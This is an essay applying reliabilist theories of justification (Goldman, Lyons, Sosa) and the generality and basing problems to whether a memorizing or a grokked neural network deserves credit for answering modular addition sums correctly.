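Suppose both networks trained on 40 + 90 modulo 113, and both answer 17. The late network computes 17 by rotation, a method that gives the right answer to every sum in the table. The early network recalls the answer that the researchers supplied. Their arithmetic was correct, and the network reproduces all 3,830 answers it trained on. If we treat those training answers as the starting beliefs, the early network's 17 also passes Goldman's test, and the claim that only the late network deserves credit for this sum fails.

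The source of the training answers matters, though. In the experiment by Doshi and colleagues, many of them were false. A true answer recalled from such a set has a poor basis, even if the network recalls it perfectly. The same network's answers to unseen sums have a better basis, because the rule behind them is nearly always right. One could object that the network learned this rule from a set that included false answers. Lyons notes in *Algorithm and Parameters* that it is controversial whether a learned process counts only if it was also learned in a reliable way.

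The complete table of 12,769 sums is also reliable, because looking up a cell always gives the right answer. Goldman calls his theory historical because justification depends on how a belief came about, not just on the believer's present state. The table meets this condition too, since the clerk worked out the entries correctly. Reliabilism therefore gives Block no reason to rank the table below the late network. The internal process matters under reliabilism, as the mechanism view requires, but only for how often that kind of process gives the right answer.

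Other philosophers have extended reliabilism to machines. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán proposes a "computational reliabilism" for algorithms, in which justification does not depend on revealing their internal mechanisms.

### The generality problem

The verdict on the early network depends on how we describe its process. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and the process that formed her belief belongs to many types, including vision, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). These types differ widely in reliability, so reliabilists can't determine whether her belief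 is justified until they choose one.

The early network's answer to 40 + 90 is also an instance of several types:

| Description of the process | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answering 40 + 90 with 17 | 100% |
| Recalling the answer to a training sum | 100% |
| Answering sums modulo 113 | About 30% to 51% |

The lower figure assumes that the network gets only its training sums right, and the higher one assumes that it also gets their reversed versions right. The same answer is therefore justified under one description and unjustified under another. The late network scores 100% under all the corresponding descriptions, so its credit doesn't depend on which one is used.

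Whether a process counts as reliable also depends on the mix of questions. Conee and Feldman adopt William Alston's definition, on which a reliable process would yield mostly truths in a wide range of situations like those we typically encounter. If nine out of ten questions repeated training sums, the early network would get about 93% right overall, assuming it also recognizes reversed pairs. Its process would then look reliable even under the broad description.

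Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilists need a principle for choosing the relevant type of process, one that gives plausible verdicts without relying on some other standard of justification. Without such a principle, a reliabilist would be like someone who explains horse races by saying that the "suitable type" of horse wins, and who decides which type is suitable after seeing the results.

### Ways of choosing the process

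One reply relies on how people ordinarily describe the way a belief was formed. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) reports an experiment in which Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of 16 prompts, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. In a follow-up, one group rated how reliable the characters' methods were, and another rated how justified their beliefs were. The two groups' ratings correlated strongly.

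People would probably say that the early network remembered 17 and the late one worked it out. That favors the description under which the early network is reliable. But Conee and Feldman point out that everyday process types can be too broad. A quick glance can justify believing that there is a tree in the yard, but not that it has a specific number of leaves. Lyons adds that a theory of how people judge justification needn't be a theory of what makes beliefs justified.

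Another approach is to choose the narrowest type that includes everything that caused the belief. Conee and Feldman object that processes of such a type may always produce the same belief. If that belief is a necessary truth, they can never produce a false one. Every correct sum is a necessary truth, so a lucky guess that 40 + 90 is 17 would count as perfectly reliable, as would Nelson's confused reasoning.

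They also describe two people who see the distinctive notches on an elm leaf. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones counts the notches, divides by six and gets nine, which he has decided means the tree is an elm. Both start from the same feature and end with the same true belief, so they fall under the same narrowest type. Yet process reliabilism was supposed to evaluate what happens in between. The early and late networks also start with the same pair and end with the same answer, so a description that omits the steps between can't distinguish them.

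James Beebe's solution starts with the algorithm and then divides its uses by every factor that changes the chance of a true result. For the early network, membership of the training set is clearly such a factor, so recall of training sums is a separate type. But it is hard to know when to stop dividing. Lyons says Dutant and Olsson showed that Beebe's method makes a belief justified if and only if it is true. The early network would then get credit even for an unseen sum that it got right by chance.

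Lyons's own proposal stops at the type defined by the complete algorithm plus its parameters, which are general variables that affect processing in a lawlike way, such as lighting or attention. He uses multiplication to illustrate different algorithms for the same task. One can look up the product in a very large table, add a number repeatedly, or use the school method of multiplying digit by digit and adding the results. These count as different processes even when they give the same answers.

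To keep process types from becoming trivially narrow, Lyons asks whether damage could remove one ability and leave another. If nobody could destroy the ability to recognize dogs without also destroying the ability to recognize cats, the two use the same algorithm. In the early network, the same weights produce answers to both trained and unseen sums, which suggests a single process with a success rate between 30% and 51%.

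Lyons's parameters could reverse this verdict. One of his examples is how closely an input matches a stored template. If closeness to a training example affects the network's processing in a similarly lawlike way, answering familiar sums is a separate and highly reliable type of process. On his theory, then, the question is partly empirical, and experiments on memorizing networks could help answer it.

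Some philosophers reply that reliabilists aren't the only ones with this problem. Bishop argues that it affects every plausible theory of justification, because people sometimes justify a belief by saying they reached it in a reliable way, and they then have to specify which way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman later argued that we can judge a process reliable without being able to specify it in detail. For example, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots using roughly the same technique, and concludes that whatever she is doing works.

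That is reasonable for basketball, but an observer who tested the early network only on sums from its training data would wrongly conclude that it could add.

Juan Comesaña proposes that the relevant type of process is believing a particular thing on the basis of particular evidence. Other theories of justification also need this relation between a belief and the evidence it is based on. Lyons objects that the proposal ignores how the believer gets from the evidence to the belief, which is what distinguishes rotation from recall.

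### Having good grounds and using them

A person can have good grounds for a belief and still hold it for bad reasons. In Beddor's example, all the detective Hercule Poirot's clues indicate that the groundskeeper committed a murder. Poirot believes it, but only because of his ouija board. His evidence supports the belief, but he isn't justified in the way he holds it. Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it.

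This is a reason not to credit a network for a rule just because researchers find it in the weights. The rule must also help produce the answer. Goldman says a belief can be suitable for someone if a reliable operation available to them would lead them to it. By that standard, Liu and Lu's networks get no credit for the rule hidden in their weights, because the networks couldn't filter those weights themselves.

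On most accounts of basing, the reason has to cause the belief, but not every causal link is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* repeats an example from Alvin Plantinga in which someone sees Sylvia, is startled, spills hot tea and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief, but it isn't a reason for it.

Kevin McCain's account excludes such cases by requiring the reasons to cause the belief directly. It also includes a test, similar to ablation, in which we hold the proposed reasons fixed, set every other direct cause to zero, and ask whether the belief would remain. If it wouldn't, those reasons are not enough to be its basis. Researchers can run this test on an addition network by removing the stored answers or the key frequencies and checking whether the answer changes.

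Doxastic accounts are harder to apply to networks. They hold that a person bases a belief on a reason by regarding it as a good reason. Nothing in the evidence about the addition networks suggests that they judge their own reasons, so on these accounts neither network's answer would have a basis.

### Credit for success through competence

The philosopher Ernest Sosa explains credit in terms of competence. An archer can hit the target by luck, and even a skillful shot can succeed by luck if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. The archer deserves credit only if the shot hits the target because of the archer's skill. Likewise, a believer deserves credit for a true belief when they reach it through competence.

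John Turri applies a similar idea to basing. He holds that a reason supports a belief in the right way when it causes the belief in a way that displays one of the person's cognitive traits, meaning a habit or disposition to form beliefs in certain circumstances. Forming a belief about a sore leg as a result of seeing Sylvia displays no such trait.

The late network clearly answers 17 through a general ability to add modulo 113. The early network answers 17 by recall, and whether that answer comes from a competence depends on whether recall can count as one.

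Memory can be a proper basis for a person's correct answer, as when an adult remembers that 7 × 8 is 56. Most of us can't remember how we learned that tigers are native to Asia, yet we seem justified in believing it. Goldman's explanation is that memory can preserve a belief's justification after the original evidence is forgotten. He also treats reliance on a trustworthy authority as a proper way to believe a mathematical truth, so the adult's belief can be justified even if it first came from a teacher.

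Calculation also depends on memory. A pupil using the school method of multiplication looks up the product of each pair of digits, and the rotation network looks up the waves for each number in its embedding. If lookup ruled out credit, neither the pupil nor the network would deserve credit.

The early network may have a competence for recall even though it fails on unseen sums. Someone who knows the products up to 12 × 12 has memorized a tiny share of all products, but we still say they know 7 × 8. According to Lyons, Sosa separates a competence from the situation in which someone uses it, such as good lighting. A person with good eyesight keeps that competence when the lights go out. Similarly, we could treat being asked a training sum as the right situation for recall. But choosing that situation raises the generality problem again, because we have to justify limiting it to the training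 set.

A better reason to rate human recall more highly is that people often notice when they don't remember an answer. Most adults asked for 17 × 24 realize they have no stored answer and either calculate one or say they don't know. The early network always outputs an answer, and memorizing networks can even become more confident about inputs outside their training data, as Attri and Guth found with photographs. If a person answered every multiplication question with the same confidence, right or wrong, we might doubt their answer to 7 × 8 as well.

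People can also check a remembered product by adding. Such connections matter in John Greco's version of reliabilism, which Beddor discusses, because it requires a belief to come from stable dispositions that are well integrated with the rest of a person's thinking. A disposition is less well integrated if it produces few beliefs and those beliefs have little relation to the person's other beliefs. The early network stores thousands of answers, but its correct answers to some sums do little to help it with others. By this standard, its recall is a weaker competence than an adult's, though it may still count as a competence.

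The two networks differ less clearly in stability. Further training removes the early network's stored answers, but a network can also lose the rule, as happens in ungrokking. If training stops, both networks keep their abilities.

### When both routes support the answer

During circuit formation, stored answers and rotation can both add to the logit of a correct answer. Psychologists describe something similar in how people read. Lyons reports wide agreement that readers can pronounce a word either by finding it in a stored vocabulary or by applying rules that turn letters into sounds. For a familiar, regularly spelled word, both methods give the same pronunciation.

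Here are three ways a network could reach the right answer to a training sum modulo 113. X and Y are wrong answers, and the other 110 candidates all score 0.

| Which route is enough by itself | Stored answers (right, X, Y) | Rotation (right, X, Y) | Total (right, X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 6, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Only stored answers | 6, 0, 0 | 2, 3, 0 | 8, 3, 0 |
| Neither | 3, 4, 0 | 3, 0, 4 | 6, 4, 4 |

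If recall and rotation are each enough to produce the right answer, the network still gives it when researchers switch one of them off. Goldman allows a belief to have several independent chains of causes and requires only one of them to be reliable throughout. Once rotation has become reliable, it can therefore justify the answer even if recall doesn't. On McCain's test, the answer rests on both routes, because each can produce it without the other.

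A simple dispositional account gives a stranger result. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, summarizes it roughly as the view that a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose that reason. The network would keep its answer after losing either route, so the answer would seem to rest on neither. By the same reasoning, if a table has a leg at each corner and a fifth in the center, no legs hold it up, because it would stand without the center leg and also without the other four.

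Lyons's theory can be stricter than Goldman's because it considers every process that helped cause the answer and the weight each received. He compares this to depth perception, which combines several visual cues in a weighted sum. The network adds its logits in much the same way, so the relevant process is the whole mixture, which still gets most unseen sums wrong during circuit formation. Unless familiar sums count as a separate type, the answer would be unjustified even if rotation alone would have produced it.

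If the stored answers alone would produce the correct answer and rotation alone would not, any credit the network deserves belongs to recall. Rotation still affects the network's confidence. In the table's second row, the stored answers alone give the right answer a probability of about 78%, and adding rotation raises this to 96%, even though rotation alone would have produced X. So if the training loss rises when researchers remove the key frequencies, rotation was contributing, but the answer may not have depended on it. To find out whether it did, they have to check whether the answer changes.

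A network's answers to training examples can also depend on the general rule. When Doshi and colleagues removed their network's most wave-like neurons, it started getting some correctly labeled training examples wrong, so its earlier answers to them must have depended on the rule. An example's presence in the training set therefore doesn't prove that the network answered it by recall.

Philosophers disagree about whether a good reason can give someone knowledge if their belief depends on something else. Keith Lehrer imagines a superstitious lawyer whose faith in a card reading convinces him that his client is innocent of a murder. The lawyer then finds a complicated but sound proof of innocence. He wants so strongly to believe that the police caught the murderer that the proof alone couldn't have convinced him, so only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer thinks the proof could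 still give him knowledge. Goldman disagrees, because the lawyer believes his client is innocent only because of the cards.

Marshall Swain defends Lehrer's verdict by counting reasons that would have caused the belief if its actual causes had been absent. On that view, a rotation circuit could be credited with an answer that the network recalled, if rotation would otherwise have produced it. Goldman's position is more convincing when the actual basis of an answer matters, because Swain's rule may establish that the network could have worked out the sum, but not that it did.

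If neither route is enough alone, the answer is based on both together. In the table's last row, the stored answers alone would give X and rotation alone would give Y, but their sum gives the right answer, so on McCain's test only the combination can be the basis. On Goldman's theory, the answer is justified if that combination is reliable, while Sosa's approach would require it to amount to a competence. One lucky sum isn't enough on either view, since two flawed routes could just as easily add up to an error.

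The theories of Goldman, Lyons and Sosa differ, but all three make credit depend on how an answer was produced, so the same answer, 17, can deserve credit in one case and not in another. Under all three, an answer recalled from memory can deserve credit. If the early network deserves less credit for a sum it was trained on, the reason must be where its stored answers came from, how narrowly its recall works, or how poorly that recall connects with its other abilities.
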